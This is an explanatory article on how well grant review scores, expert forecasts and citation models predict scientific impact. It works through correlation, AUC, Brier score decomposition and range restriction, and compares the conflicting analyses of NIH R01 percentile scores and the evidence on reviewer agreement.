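# Can scientific impact be predicted in advance? The evidence from grant scores, expert judgement, citations and prediction markets

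## What is being predicted, and how accuracy is measured

Science funding depends on predictions. Like most public funders, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks scientists to score applications for research that hasn't been done yet, then funds mostly those with the best scores. Journal editors make similar judgements about manuscripts. Psychologists and economists have asked colleagues to estimate, or bet on, the probability that a published finding will hold up when the experiment is repeated, and computer scientists have trained models to predict which papers will gather citations.

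Researchers can check predictions of scientific impact by comparing them with what later happened. How accurate the predictions appear depends heavily on which outcome the researchers choose, how much the forecasters already knew, and how the comparison is made, so the same grant scores can look worthless or respectable.

### Used, true, or better than a rival

Suppose a team proposes a new way to train image classifiers. A forecaster could try to predict the method's impact, meaning how much later work will use it, which people usually measure by counting citations or patents. The forecaster could also try to predict its validity, meaning whether the improvement the team reports is real. The usual check is replication, which means testing the claim again on new data. A much narrower question is whether the method will beat a named competitor on a particular benchmark, since that involves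 only two methods and one test.

The same work can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Hundreds of papers may cite a false finding, some of them to refute it, while a true finding about a dull question goes uncited. A method may get the best score on its benchmark but go unused because it needs ten times as much computing power as the alternatives. So a panel's success at identifying findings that replicate doesn't show that it can identify influential ones.

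Universities often treat the first two questions as one. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, object that hiring and promotion committees treat citation counts as the thing to maximise. They propose treating citations as a possible predictor of quality, to be tested against an independent measure such as replication.

### When the forecaster makes the prediction

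A grant reviewer sees a plan, a budget and the applicant's record. Someone forecasting whether a published result will replicate has far more information, including the sample size, the effect size and the strength of the statistical evidence. When a model predicts a paper's ten-year citation total from its first two years, part of that total is already in the input. A paper with 20 citations after two years will have at least 20 after ten, so some of the model's apparent accuracy comes from citations that have already been counted.

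This matters because funders choosing among proposals can use only the earliest kind of prediction. A model that needs two years of citations is too late for them, though it may help someone decide which papers to replicate or whom to promote.

The longer the gap between a prediction and the measurement of impact, the more events unrelated to the work can affect the result. *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication* makes this point about judging editors by later citations. Between the editor's decision and the citation count, the journal may have risen in standing or the topic may have become fashionable, and an editor who foresaw neither could still have been right about the paper.

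### Correlation and AUC

The most common yardstick is the correlation coefficient, written $r$, which runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Take four projects that reviewers scored 1, 2, 3 and 4 (higher is better here), and that later received 2, 1, 4 and 3 citations. For each project, multiply the distance of its score from the average score by the distance of its citations from the average citation count, and add up the products:

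$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{5 \times 5}} = 0.6$$

The reviewers got the broad order right, but they had the top two projects in the wrong order, and the bottom two as well. Squaring $r$ gives the share of the variation in outcomes that a straight-line prediction from the scores accounts for, which is 36% here. Squaring makes small correlations much smaller, so $r = 0.1$ corresponds to 1%.

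When the outcome is a yes or a no, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve) instead. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. For example, suppose two projects succeeded, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three failed, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The success has the higher score in five of the six possible success–failure pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

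The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the example leaves it at 0.83, so it can't show whether stated probabilities are too high or too low. It also doesn't depend on how common success is, so replacing each failure with ten copies of itself wouldn't change it. That makes the AUC useful for comparing studies, but it can make a forecaster look better than they are when successes are rare. For example, a screen that flags 80% of eventual successes and 20% of eventual failures has an AUC of 0.8. If half of 1,000 projects succeed, 400 of the 500 flagged projects are successes. If only ten succeed, the screen flags eight of them along with 198 failures, so 96% of the projects a funder backs by following it will fail.

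### The Brier score

The standard measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed it so that forecasters could not improve their score by "hedging", that is, by announcing something other than what they believed. The score is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

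A forecast of 0.7 gets a penalty of $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 either way.

To see why bluffing does not pay, take someone who believes an event has a 70% chance. By their own lights, saying 0.7 will cost on average $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. Saying 0.9 to look decisive will cost 0.25, and claiming certainty will cost 0.30. (Brier's original version added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it ran from 0 to 2, and for yes-or-no events its values are exactly double today's.)

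A single average hides why a forecaster did well or badly. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into parts, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. In a given group the forecaster said $p$ and the event happened in a fraction $q$ of cases, so the average cost in that group is

$$q(p-1)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

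The first term on the right is the forecaster's calibration error, the squared gap between what they said and how often it came true. The second is what remains even if they say exactly the right number. Averaged over the groups, that second term equals $b(1-b)$, where $b$ is the overall success rate or base rate, minus the spread of the groups' success rates around $b$. Hence

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (q_k - b)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{b(1-b)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

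with $w_k$ the share of forecasts in group $k$. Resolution carries a minus sign because separating likely cases from unlikely ones lowers the score.

Suppose a forecaster gives 50 published claims a 0.9 chance of replicating and another 50 a 0.3 chance. In the first group 40 replicate, and in the second 10 do. The base rate is 50%, so uncertainty is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Each forecast is 0.1 higher than its group's replication rate, so the calibration error is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The replication rates, 80% and 20%, are each 0.3 from the base rate, so resolution is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The Brier score is $0.01 - 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17$.

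A colleague who gives every claim a probability of 0.5 has no calibration error but scores 0.25, so good calibration doesn't require any ability to tell true claims from false ones. Calibration error is also easier to correct than poor resolution. Anyone who noticed the first forecaster's habit could read "0.9" as 0.8 and "0.3" as 0.2, which would lower the score to 0.16. Relabelling can't help the colleague in this way, because the colleague gives every claim the same probability. Resolution counts separation in either direction. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out, someone who is always certain and always wrong has the highest possible resolution, and the whole penalty is calibration error.

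### The score to beat

The uncertainty term equals the score of a forecaster who always predicts the base rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses this score as the benchmark for a useful forecast. A forecaster whose resolution does not exceed their calibration error would have done at least as well by predicting the base rate every time.

When half the cases succeed, this benchmark is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, the same as always answering 50%. COS, the Center for Open Science, used 0.25 as the baseline in a public contest to predict replications, which was reasonable because close to half of the claims in each round replicated. It would be the wrong baseline at other success rates. If 70% of cases succeed, always answering 70% scores $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, so a forecaster who scores 0.23 beats the 0.25 baseline but does worse than someone who knows only the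 success rate. At a 10% success rate, the benchmark falls to 0.09. Plain accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, also needs a baseline that reflects the success rate, since always predicting success is 70% accurate when 70% of cases succeed.

Forecasters don't know the base rate in advance. Brier worked through a case in which it rained on three days out of ten. Always saying 0.3 gives a score of 0.21 on today's scale, while always saying 0.2, a plausible guess from past climate, gives 0.22. The penalty for misjudging the base rate is small here because it grows with the square of the error. Someone who assumes that half the projects in a new field will work when only a tenth do scores 0.25, instead of the 0.09 they would get by using the correct rate.

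### Range restriction

Funders score every application, but they see outcomes only for the ones they fund, as Wang (2026) stresses in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*. This distorts the correlations between scores and outcomes.

Suppose reviewers score eight applications from 1 to 8, where 8 is best, and the projects would earn the following numbers of citations.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
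|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 20 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 80 | 50 | 70 |

Across all eight projects, the correlation is 0.76, and every project in the top half by score outperforms every project in the bottom half. If the funder pays for only the top four, with scores of 5 to 8, the correlation among them is exactly zero, so an analyst who saw only the funded projects would find no sign that the scores predict anything.

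Statisticians call this range restriction. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) gives the everyday example of a study of age and athletic performance that recruits only college students. It will find little effect of age, although toddlers and eighty-year-olds run more slowly. Range restriction can also greatly weaken a correlation in real data. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) describes a screening test for trainee pilots, developed by the psychologist Thorndike, whose scores correlated at 0.64 with completing the training, but at only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores.

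Selection distorts the correlation further when the chooser weighs more than one criterion. A student who gets into graduate school despite poor test scores probably impressed the committee in some other way, perhaps with research experience. Comparing that student with one who had high scores and no experience does not isolate the effect of the scores. In Small's simulations, committees that weighed their criteria badly could even produce negative correlations between test scores and performance among the students they admitted, although the test did predict performance in the full pool. Lindner and Nakamura see the same problem with grants, because officials who fund an application with a mediocre score usually have a reason for choosing it and often negotiate changes to the project first.

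Comparing funded with rejected applicants would not show whether reviewers chose well, because the money itself helps people produce papers. *Does peer review choose the best science?* studies only funded grants for this reason. Reviewers could therefore be very good at screening out bad proposals even if the correlation between scores and outcomes is weak among funded grants. That correlation only helps show whether the scores can rank proposals that are all good enough to fund.

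### Heavy-tailed outcomes

Citation counts are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few papers receive a large share of the total. In *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian conference on artificial intelligence, the mean is 6.5 citations per paper and the median is 2. Three quarters of the papers have at most 6 citations, and the top 1% hold 27% of the total. *StatCite* (2026) finds that about a fifth of the articles in a network of statistics papers receive about 80% of the citations.

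A few extreme values can greatly change averages and correlations in such data. If the third of the four projects with scores of 1 to 4 earned 40 citations instead of 4, the order of the projects would stay the same and the reviewers would be just as good at ranking, yet the correlation would drop from 0.6 to about 0.29. Analysts therefore often use logarithms, or each paper's percentile among papers of the same field and year. Both reduce the influence of outliers, but with percentiles the step from the 98th to the 99th counts the same as the step from the 50th to the 51st, although a funder who cares about total impact may care mostly about the top.

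Someone who is good at predicting which papers will land above the median may not be good at predicting which will land in the top 1%. The second skill is much harder to study because top-1% papers are so rare. A random sample of 100 papers has a 37% chance of containing none.

### What citations leave out

*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) calls citation count the field's primary proxy for research impact, and other fields use it the same way. Citation counts are easy to collect and available for almost every paper, but their faults are well documented.

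*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that some citations criticise the cited work and some are background filler. Lindner and Nakamura argue that authors choose references largely to persuade readers, and so favour studies with striking results over equally relevant ones with small or null results. According to *Does evaluative scientometrics lose its main focus on scientific quality*, MacRoberts and MacRoberts checked whether scientists cite the work they use, and found that some publications were used but rarely or never cited, while others got credit mainly through secondary sources. Dougherty and Horne list factors that correlate with citation counts but have little to do with the science, including title length, the size of the author's social network and whether the topic is hot.

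These faults can bias measured accuracy in either direction. Random noise in citations makes every predictor look weaker than it is, because even a perfect judge of importance could not foresee it. Prestige can make predictors look stronger than they are. If reviewers give high scores to famous applicants, and readers cite famous authors more, scores and citations will agree even when the reviewers learned nothing from the proposal. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) tries to limit this by adjusting for how widely an author's earlier work was already cited.

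Recent papers are also hard to judge by citations, because they have not had time to collect them. Late recognition is probably a smaller problem than its reputation suggests. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (2026) puts "sleeping beauties", papers that go unnoticed for years before being discovered, at 0.01% of all papers. Some studies use patents instead, which at least show that somebody saw a practical use for the research. But much valuable research, such as a theorem or a well-run null result, offers nothing to patent.

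## Grant scores compared with what the grants produced

NIH is the world's largest funder of biomedical research, and its reviewers give a numerical score to every application they discuss. Researchers have matched these scores to the papers, citations and patents the funded projects produced. Most of this work is on the R01, a renewable grant for a single research project. R01s account for about half of what NIH spends on grants to outside scientists.

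### From reviewers' votes to a percentile

Each application goes to a panel of scientists called a study section. At least three members read it closely, write critiques and score it from 1 (exceptional) to 9. The panel normally discusses only the half of its applications with the best preliminary scores. After the discussion, every voting member scores the application, including those who wrote no critique, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). Staff then average these scores, round to one decimal place and multiply by ten. In an example from NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, an average of 1.34 becomes a score of 13.

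Some panels score more generously than others, so NIH also converts R01 scores into percentiles. The percentile ranks an application against others reviewed by the same study section at its last three meetings, about a year's worth, according to NINDS's *Scoring and Summary Statements*. An application that comes 20th out of 200 is at about the 10th percentile. NIAID's *Questions and Answers Table of Contents* adds that percentiles counteract "score creep", reviewers' tendency to give better scores over time.

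The percentile ranks an application within one panel. If one study section attracts much stronger applications than another, its 10th-percentile application may be better than the other's 5th, and the percentiles alone would not show this.

### The payline and its abolition

Until recently, about half of NIH's institutes chose which applications to fund almost mechanically, using a percentile cutoff called a payline. With a payline at the 12th percentile, NIAID automatically funded every R01 application that ranked 12 or lower and had no administrative problems. NIAID lists paylines of 20 to 22 for 1999 to 2001, but it began fiscal year 2017 with an interim payline of 10 for established investigators (NIAID, 2016). At that level, a few percentile points could decide whether a laboratory received a grant worth more than a million dollars.

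An institute with a payline of 10 may fund more or less than 10% of its applicants, because study sections rank applications bound for several institutes together. *Success Rate, Percentile Ranks and Grant Budgets*, from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), notes that the institute's applications tend to score better than the NIH average. NIGMS reported an R01 success rate of 28.3% in fiscal 2017.

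NIH has dropped paylines. NIH (2025) announced that from the January 2026 funding round its institutes would weigh scores alongside written critiques, health priorities, career stage and the geographic spread of funding. In August 2026 it proposed to stop reporting scores and percentiles. Panels would still vote, but applicants and NIH staff would learn only whether an application was "most competitive" (the top 25%), "competitive" (the next 25%) or not discussed. A working group had reviewed the research on how well scores predict outcomes, and NIH now describes the scores as estimates with "imperfect discriminative ability".

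Comments on the change closed on 13 October 2026, and it was still a proposal at the start of November. The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS, 2026) opposes it. Marcum (2026) also opposes it in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, objecting that a single "competitive" label would cover both an application that narrowly missed funding and one that needs a complete redesign. He also expects NIH staff to build their own unofficial rankings from the written critiques.

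Grant money has become tighter. In *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (2026), DrugMonkey, a pseudonymous blogger who reviews for NIH, cites agency data showing that the percentile at which practically every application gets funded fell from about 9 to 4 in fiscal 2025. The blogger also suspects, from memory of one panel's discussions, that NIH passed over applications in single-digit percentiles in 2026 while funding others that had scored much worse. Panels are also discussing fewer applications. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* sets the share discussed at 30–35% for the January 2027 round.

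If percentiles are weak predictors of later success, NIH loses little by hiding them. The evidence comes mainly from two analyses, which reached opposite conclusions about the same grants.

### Better scores, more citations

In *Big names or big ideas* (2015), the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations those papers received up to 2013, and the patents that acknowledged the grant or cited its papers. The median was 116 citations per grant and the mean was 291, with a standard deviation of 574.

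Li and Agha wanted to know whether reviewers learn anything from a proposal that an administrator couldn't get from the applicant's CV, since prestige alone can raise both scores and citations. They looked for what they call value-added, the part of the relationship between scores and outcomes that remains after adjusting for the applicant's record. The term comes from research on teachers, which measures how much pupils improve beyond what their earlier results would predict.

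Their model treats the expected number of citations as

$$E(\text{citations}) = \exp(\beta \times \text{percentile} + \text{controls}).$$

With all the controls, $\beta$ is −0.0158, so each extra percentile point (a worse score) goes with about 1.6% fewer citations. Percentiles among the funded grants had a standard deviation of 10.17 points, so a grant that scored one standard deviation worse would receive about 15% fewer citations ($1 - \exp(-0.0158 \times 10.17) \approx 0.15$).

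Li and Agha added the controls in stages, to see how much of the relationship each could explain away.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Fewer citations per SD of worse score | Fewer papers per SD of worse score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.6% | 14.6% |
| Study section, year and institute | 19.6% | 8.8% |
| Also the applicant's publication record | 15.2% | 7.4% |
| Also degrees, experience, earlier grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | 14.8% | 7.3% |

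The second row compares only grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year, which controls for differences in citation habits between fields and for the extra time older papers have had to collect citations. The third row adds the number of papers the applicant had published in the previous five years, their citations up to the date of review, and how many were among the most cited. About three quarters of the citation effect remains after this step, and the other controls hardly change it. So the scores contain information that isn't in the applicant's record, or at least not in the parts Li and Agha could measure. Reviewers may also know things about an applicant that aren't in any database, such as a reputation for careful work or having many friends who will cite the results.

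The scores were even better at predicting the most cited papers. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 16% fewer papers in the top 5% by citations, 19% fewer in the top 1% and 22% fewer in the top 0.1%. It was also associated with 14% fewer patents, about the same as the difference for citations, whether Li and Agha counted patents that acknowledged the grant or patents that cited its papers. They think the patent figure is probably too low, because many patents take longer to appear than the period their data covered.

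The relationship was steepest among the applications that reviewers liked best. Grants scored near the zero percentile each produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than grants around the 10th percentile. That is one extra paper for every 20 grants, enough to double the average rate. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles the difference was only 0.0004, or one paper for every 2,500 grants. Critics of NIH had argued that tight budgets push panels away from risky, important projects. Li and Agha take their result as evidence against this, since the best-scored grants produced the largest number of exceptional papers.

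Panels showed no comparable ability to avoid funding rarely cited papers. After the adjustments, grants with better scores produced slightly more papers in the bottom half of the citation distribution, and scores had no visible relationship with the number in the bottom fifth. This may be because better-scored grants produced more papers of most kinds.

The results held up when Li and Agha extended the publication window to ten years and when they adjusted for the size of each award. When they credited a grant with every paper its holder published in the next five years, whether or not it acknowledged the grant, the effect shrank from 1.6% to 1% per percentile point. One would expect this drop if the reviewers had been judging the proposed project, because the broader count includes papers unrelated to it.

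Many readers thought the study vindicated NIH. The economist Pierre Azoulay told *The Scientist* that the agency was "doing a pretty good job."

### The same grants, the opposite verdict

A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed Li and Agha's data, keeping only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better. The full sample included grants that had scored worse than the 40th percentile and would have had no chance of funding by 2016. Paylines had seldom gone above the 20th percentile and were near the 10th at some institutes. Fang and colleagues thought the useful question was whether percentiles could distinguish between strong applications.

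They still found that each additional percentile point was associated with an average of 9.6 fewer citations. But a straight-line prediction from the scores explained only 0.78% of the variation in citations. A random forest, a machine-learning method that can pick up curved relationships, explained 0.98%. The scores had an AUC of 0.54 for telling grants with above-median citations from the rest, where guessing would give 0.5. Grants in the more cited half had a mean percentile of 9.2, compared with 9.9 for the less cited half.

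Of the 1,987 grants with the best scores (a percentile that rounded to zero), 334, or 17%, led to no recorded citations. Some of these grants may have produced cited work that the databases missed because the scientists forgot to acknowledge the grant.

Fang and colleagues found that grants scored at the 2nd percentile or better received significantly more citations than those with worse scores. From the 3rd percentile to the 20th, they could not distinguish between neighbouring scores. They suggested that reviewers might only need to identify the top fifth of applications, and NIH could then choose among these by lottery or according to its priorities.

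They also thought even this weak correlation might be inflated. Papers received about twice as many citations in 2004 as in 1980, and as paylines fell, newer grants tended to have better percentiles. That would link good scores to high citation counts even if reviewers had no skill. But Li and Agha's adjustment for year and panel removes this problem, and it slightly increased the citation effect in their full sample.

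Differences in the grants' ages and fields probably also make reviewers look worse than they were. By 2013, a grant from 1980 had had more than three decades to collect citations, while one from 2008 had had five years. Papers in some fields also contain more references than papers in others, which affects how often work in those fields is cited. Fang and colleagues' correlation doesn't adjust for either difference, even though NIH never asked a panel to rank a 1980 immunology proposal against a 2008 proposal on bone disease.

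### How both results can hold

The two analyses disagree much less about the numbers than about what to call them. For a straight-line relationship, the correlation equals the change in citations that goes with one standard deviation of score, divided by the standard deviation of citations. With Li and Agha's mean of 291 citations and their fully adjusted effect of 15%,

$$r \approx \frac{0.15 \times 291}{574} \approx 0.08, \qquad r^2 \approx 0.006.$$

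The unadjusted effect of 18.6% gives a correlation of about 0.09, as does Fang and colleagues' squared correlation of 0.0078. This is only an illustration, because the samples and adjustments differ and Li and Agha did not fit a straight line. Still, a 15% fall in average citations and a correlation below 0.1 can both be true of the same reviewers, because citations vary so much between grants that a sizeable difference in the average is small compared with the spread.

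The choice of sample seems to explain little of the disagreement, although restricting the range of scores usually weakens a correlation. In the restricted sample, one standard deviation of score was only 5.6 points, but at 9.6 citations per point it still corresponded to about 54 citations. In Li and Agha's full sample, one standard deviation was 10.2 points, and the unadjusted effect was also 54 citations. The relationship is roughly twice as steep per point among the best applications, which offsets the narrower range.

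Scores are close to useless for predicting which of two grants will receive more citations. Suppose citations follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed quantities, with the mean and standard deviation that Li and Agha report. If two grants' scores differ by one standard deviation, the grant with the better score will receive more citations about 54% of the time. A scientist who misses funding by three percentile points may therefore have been unlucky.

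Scores can be more useful to a funder that supports thousands of grants, because the luck of individual projects largely averages out. Suppose an institute can fund half of the applications in the top 20 percentiles. If it chooses those with the better scores, their average percentile will be about 5, compared with 10 if it chooses at random. At 9.6 citations per percentile point, choosing by score would yield about 48 more citations per grant, a gain of roughly 16% of the overall mean. Li and Agha's adjusted estimate, which excludes what the institute could have predicted from the applicants' records, gives a gain of about 8%. Neither gain is trivial, since both methods spend the same amount on grants, but a full comparison would also count the time reviewers spend producing the scores.

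How useful the scores appear also depends on the outcome measured. Fang and colleagues' AUC measures how well scores separate grants above the median from those below it, so a grant with 130 citations counts as much as one with 5,000. Li and Agha's averages give most weight to grants with thousands of citations, which the scores in their study predicted best. The AUC and the 17% of top-scored grants without citations are more relevant to a funder that wants to avoid wasted grants, while one that hopes to fund a few major discoveries has better reason to use the scores.

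NIH's proposed "most competitive" category would give an application at the 1st percentile the same label as one at the 24th. By Li and Agha's adjusted estimate, a grant at the 20th percentile is expected to produce about 21% fewer citations than one at the 5th. Staff who can't see the percentiles would have to use their own judgement to tell such applications apart.

There is a little evidence that NIH officials have some skill at choosing grants themselves. About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's sample had percentiles worse than 50, so somebody at NIH must have chosen them against the panel's advice. Among these grants, those with worse scores received more citations, the reverse of the usual pattern. But these were rare exceptions, for which an official presumably had an unusually good reason. The same officials might do much worse if they had to choose every grant this way.

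### What single institutes found

Studies of individual NIH institutes have produced weaker and less consistent results. Fang and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 400 renewal grants at the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which found no correlation between a grant's percentile and the number of papers it produced. *Percentile Ranking and Citation Impact of a Large Cohort* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2014) examined 1,492 grants from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and also found no relationship between percentile and papers or citations after correcting for many other variables.

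A larger study from the same institute did find an association. In *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, Lauer, Danthi and colleagues (2015) followed 6,873 new heart-research grants awarded between 1980 and 2011. They counted "top-10%" papers, which received more citations than 90% of papers of the same type, topic and year. This measure is fairer than raw citations because it compares papers only with others that had the same opportunity to be cited. The grants led to 62,468 papers, of which 13,507 (22%) reached the top 10%, an average of about two per grant. Grants with better percentiles produced more of these papers, but Lauer and colleagues call the association modest.

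Researchers at the National Institute of Mental Health examined 1,755 new grants that the institute had funded for at least two years between 2000 and 2009. They found no association between a grant's percentile score and its productivity or citation impact, even after accounting for subject, year of publication, and the length and size of the grant.

Small samples can explain only some of these null results. If the true correlation were 0.09, a study of 400 grants would miss it more than half the time at the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a study of 1,755 would miss it only about 4% of the time. So either the relationship was weaker at the mental-health institute or its researchers measured something different.

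The mental-health sample differed from Li and Agha's NIH-wide sample in at least two ways that could matter. It contained only new grants, whereas 44% of Li and Agha's were renewals of existing projects. Renewals received 49% more citations than new grants with the same percentile and similar applicants. If panels also gave renewals better scores, as seems likely, some of the raw correlation across NIH would come from distinguishing established projects from new ones, which takes little foresight. The mental-health grants also came from a single decade and institute, so the best and worst scores were probably closer together. A study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.05 nearly half the time.

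*The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) also reports a relationship between review scores and the papers and citations that followed. The paper presents this as groundwork for prospective tests, in which researchers would set up different forms of review and then follow the results.

Lindner and Nakamura doubt that any study of this kind can settle whether NIH review works. Nakamura was at NIH's Center for Scientific Review and helped supply the data that Fang and colleagues used. They used a large dataset to check whether funded grants meet the conditions for a fair test of review. They concluded that the grants do not, because the range of scores is too narrow, officials choose which grants to fund outside that range and often reshape them, and citations are a poor measure of scientific worth.

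The narrow range of percentiles is a weak objection to the study by Fang and colleagues, because they asked only whether these separate the strongest applications from one another, and a narrow range suits that question.

The hand-picked exceptions distort the results more if there were many of them, and the sources disagree on how many there were. Li and Agha put them at fewer than 3% of awards at the time they wrote, and treat them as too rare to cause much bias. Fang and colleagues cite a US government audit that found 13% of R01 grants in fiscal years 2003 to 2007 had scores worse than the payline. If officials picked unusually promising projects, the exceptions would make scores look less predictive than they are. But Fang and colleagues note that these grants often came late in the year with reduced budgets, which would hurt their output and make the scores look more predictive. The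 published correlations don't show which effect was larger.

### The applications that NIH turned down

None of these studies can measure how many important projects NIH rejects. Li and Agha admit this, but think it unlikely that panels systematically turn away the best work, since among the grants they could observe, those with better scores produced more influential research. They are assuming that this pattern continues below the payline. It may not, because in their own results the relationship between scores and top-0.1% papers had almost disappeared by the 20th to 30th percentiles.

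Even a panel that ranks applications well can leave most of the potential landmark papers unfunded when the funder rejects far more applications than it accepts. NIH funded 14% of applications in 2013, so there were about six rejections for every award. Suppose a rejected project, if funded, would have been only a quarter as likely as a project that won an award to produce a landmark paper. The rejected projects would still have included about one and a half times as many potential landmark papers as the funded ones.

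Comparing funded applicants with rejected ones is an imperfect test of reviewers' scores, because the grant itself helps the winners publish more. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff, whose proposals should be nearly identical in quality. But these applicants also have nearly identical scores, so the comparison measures the effect of the funding rather than how well reviewers judged the proposals.

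A better test of the reviewers would compare rejected applicants with one another. None of them got the grant, so NIH's money could not explain any relationship between their scores and their later work. Li and Agha compared only funded grants for the same reason. But the proposed projects may never have taken place, so researchers would have to count everything the applicants published afterwards. Scores predicted that broader outcome less well even among grant holders. Some applicants would also win funding later with a revised proposal, and they would probably not be a random selection. Applications that the panel never discussed have no final score.

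Unexpected funding gives researchers another way to compare scores with results. The 2009 US stimulus package gave NIAID an extra $1.12 billion over two years, and NIAID used part of it for two-year R01 grants to applications between the 12th and 25th percentiles. Researchers can compare these projects with regular grants because both groups received funding. However, the stimulus grants were shorter, which complicates the comparison, and the 25th percentile is still well within the better half of applications.

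Outside researchers also need the scores of rejected applications, which Marcum wants NIH to publish alongside those of funded ones. These data could become more informative now that NIH's institutes no longer have to fund mainly in order of percentile. The institutes may support more projects from the middle of the range, though officials will not pick them at random. If NIH adopts its August proposal, it will still calculate scores but stop releasing them, even to applicants.

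## Duplicate reviews, rejected papers and novel proposals

Researchers can learn something about reviewers' accuracy without waiting for citations by sending the same work to two independent panels. If one panel ranks proposal A above proposal B and the other ranks B above A, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the projects achieve. The more often panels disagree, the less accurate a typical panel can be.

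### How disagreement limits accuracy

Think of a panel's score as the sum of two parts. One is an opinion that any panel would share, and the other depends on who happened to be in the room. If the second part has nothing to do with how the project turns out, only the shared part can predict anything. When the scores of two such panels correlate at $\rho$, the shared part makes up a fraction $\rho$ of the variation in scores, and it follows that

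$$r(\text{score, outcome}) \le \sqrt{\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.25$, the correlation between one panel's scores and the outcome can't exceed 0.5, even if the shared opinion predicts the outcome perfectly.

Averaging more reviewers raises the limit, because their individual quirks partly cancel while the shared opinion remains. If single reviewers correlate at $\rho_1$, the averages of two separate groups of $k$ reviewers correlate at

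$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}.$$

| Reviewers averaged ($\rho_1 = 0.3$) | Agreement between two such averages | Highest possible correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The first few extra reviewers help most. In 2008 an NIH working group recommended that "optimally 4 or more" people review each application. *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review* criticises this as too vague, because the number of reviewers strongly affects the precision of a score.

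Averaging can't remove mistakes that all the reviewers make, so high agreement doesn't prove that they are right. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the example of two committees that both accept whichever papers have the most references. The committees would agree perfectly and learn nothing about quality. Cortes and Lawrence add that inconsistent errors may be better than consistent ones. A good paper of an unfashionable kind will eventually get past inconsistent committees, but committees that share a prejudice will reject it every time. *Registered report protocol* points out that some disagreement is also a sign that a panel's members know different things.

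### Mock NIH panels

NIH doesn't release records of its real reviews, so Pier, Brauer and colleagues simulated the review process in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018). They assembled panels of scientists and studied 43 reviewers' scores and written critiques of the same 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree on the scores or on the applications' strengths and weaknesses. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on which reviewer an application went to than on the research it proposed.

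*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a set of slides by team members Carnes and Pier (2017), reports agreement before and after the panels met using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Before discussion, alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels. Discussion had led reviewers on the same panel to a common view, but that view differed from panel to panel. Someone who sat on only one panel might reasonably have taken its agreement as a sign that it had found the right answer.

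The study probably understates how well reviewers can sort applications in general. According to UW–Madison, where the team worked, reviewers could not distinguish between the proposals that remained after the weaker ones were removed. The studies of funded grants similarly covered a narrow range of scores. This study's sample was also small, at 25 applications.

Near-zero agreement is compatible with Li and Agha's finding that NIH scores predict citations. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.09 between scores and citations, roughly the figure in their data, requires two panels to correlate at only $0.09^2 \approx 0.008$. No study of 25 applications could distinguish that from zero. Panels can therefore disagree about almost every individual application and still have a detectable preference for the better ones over 100,000 grants.

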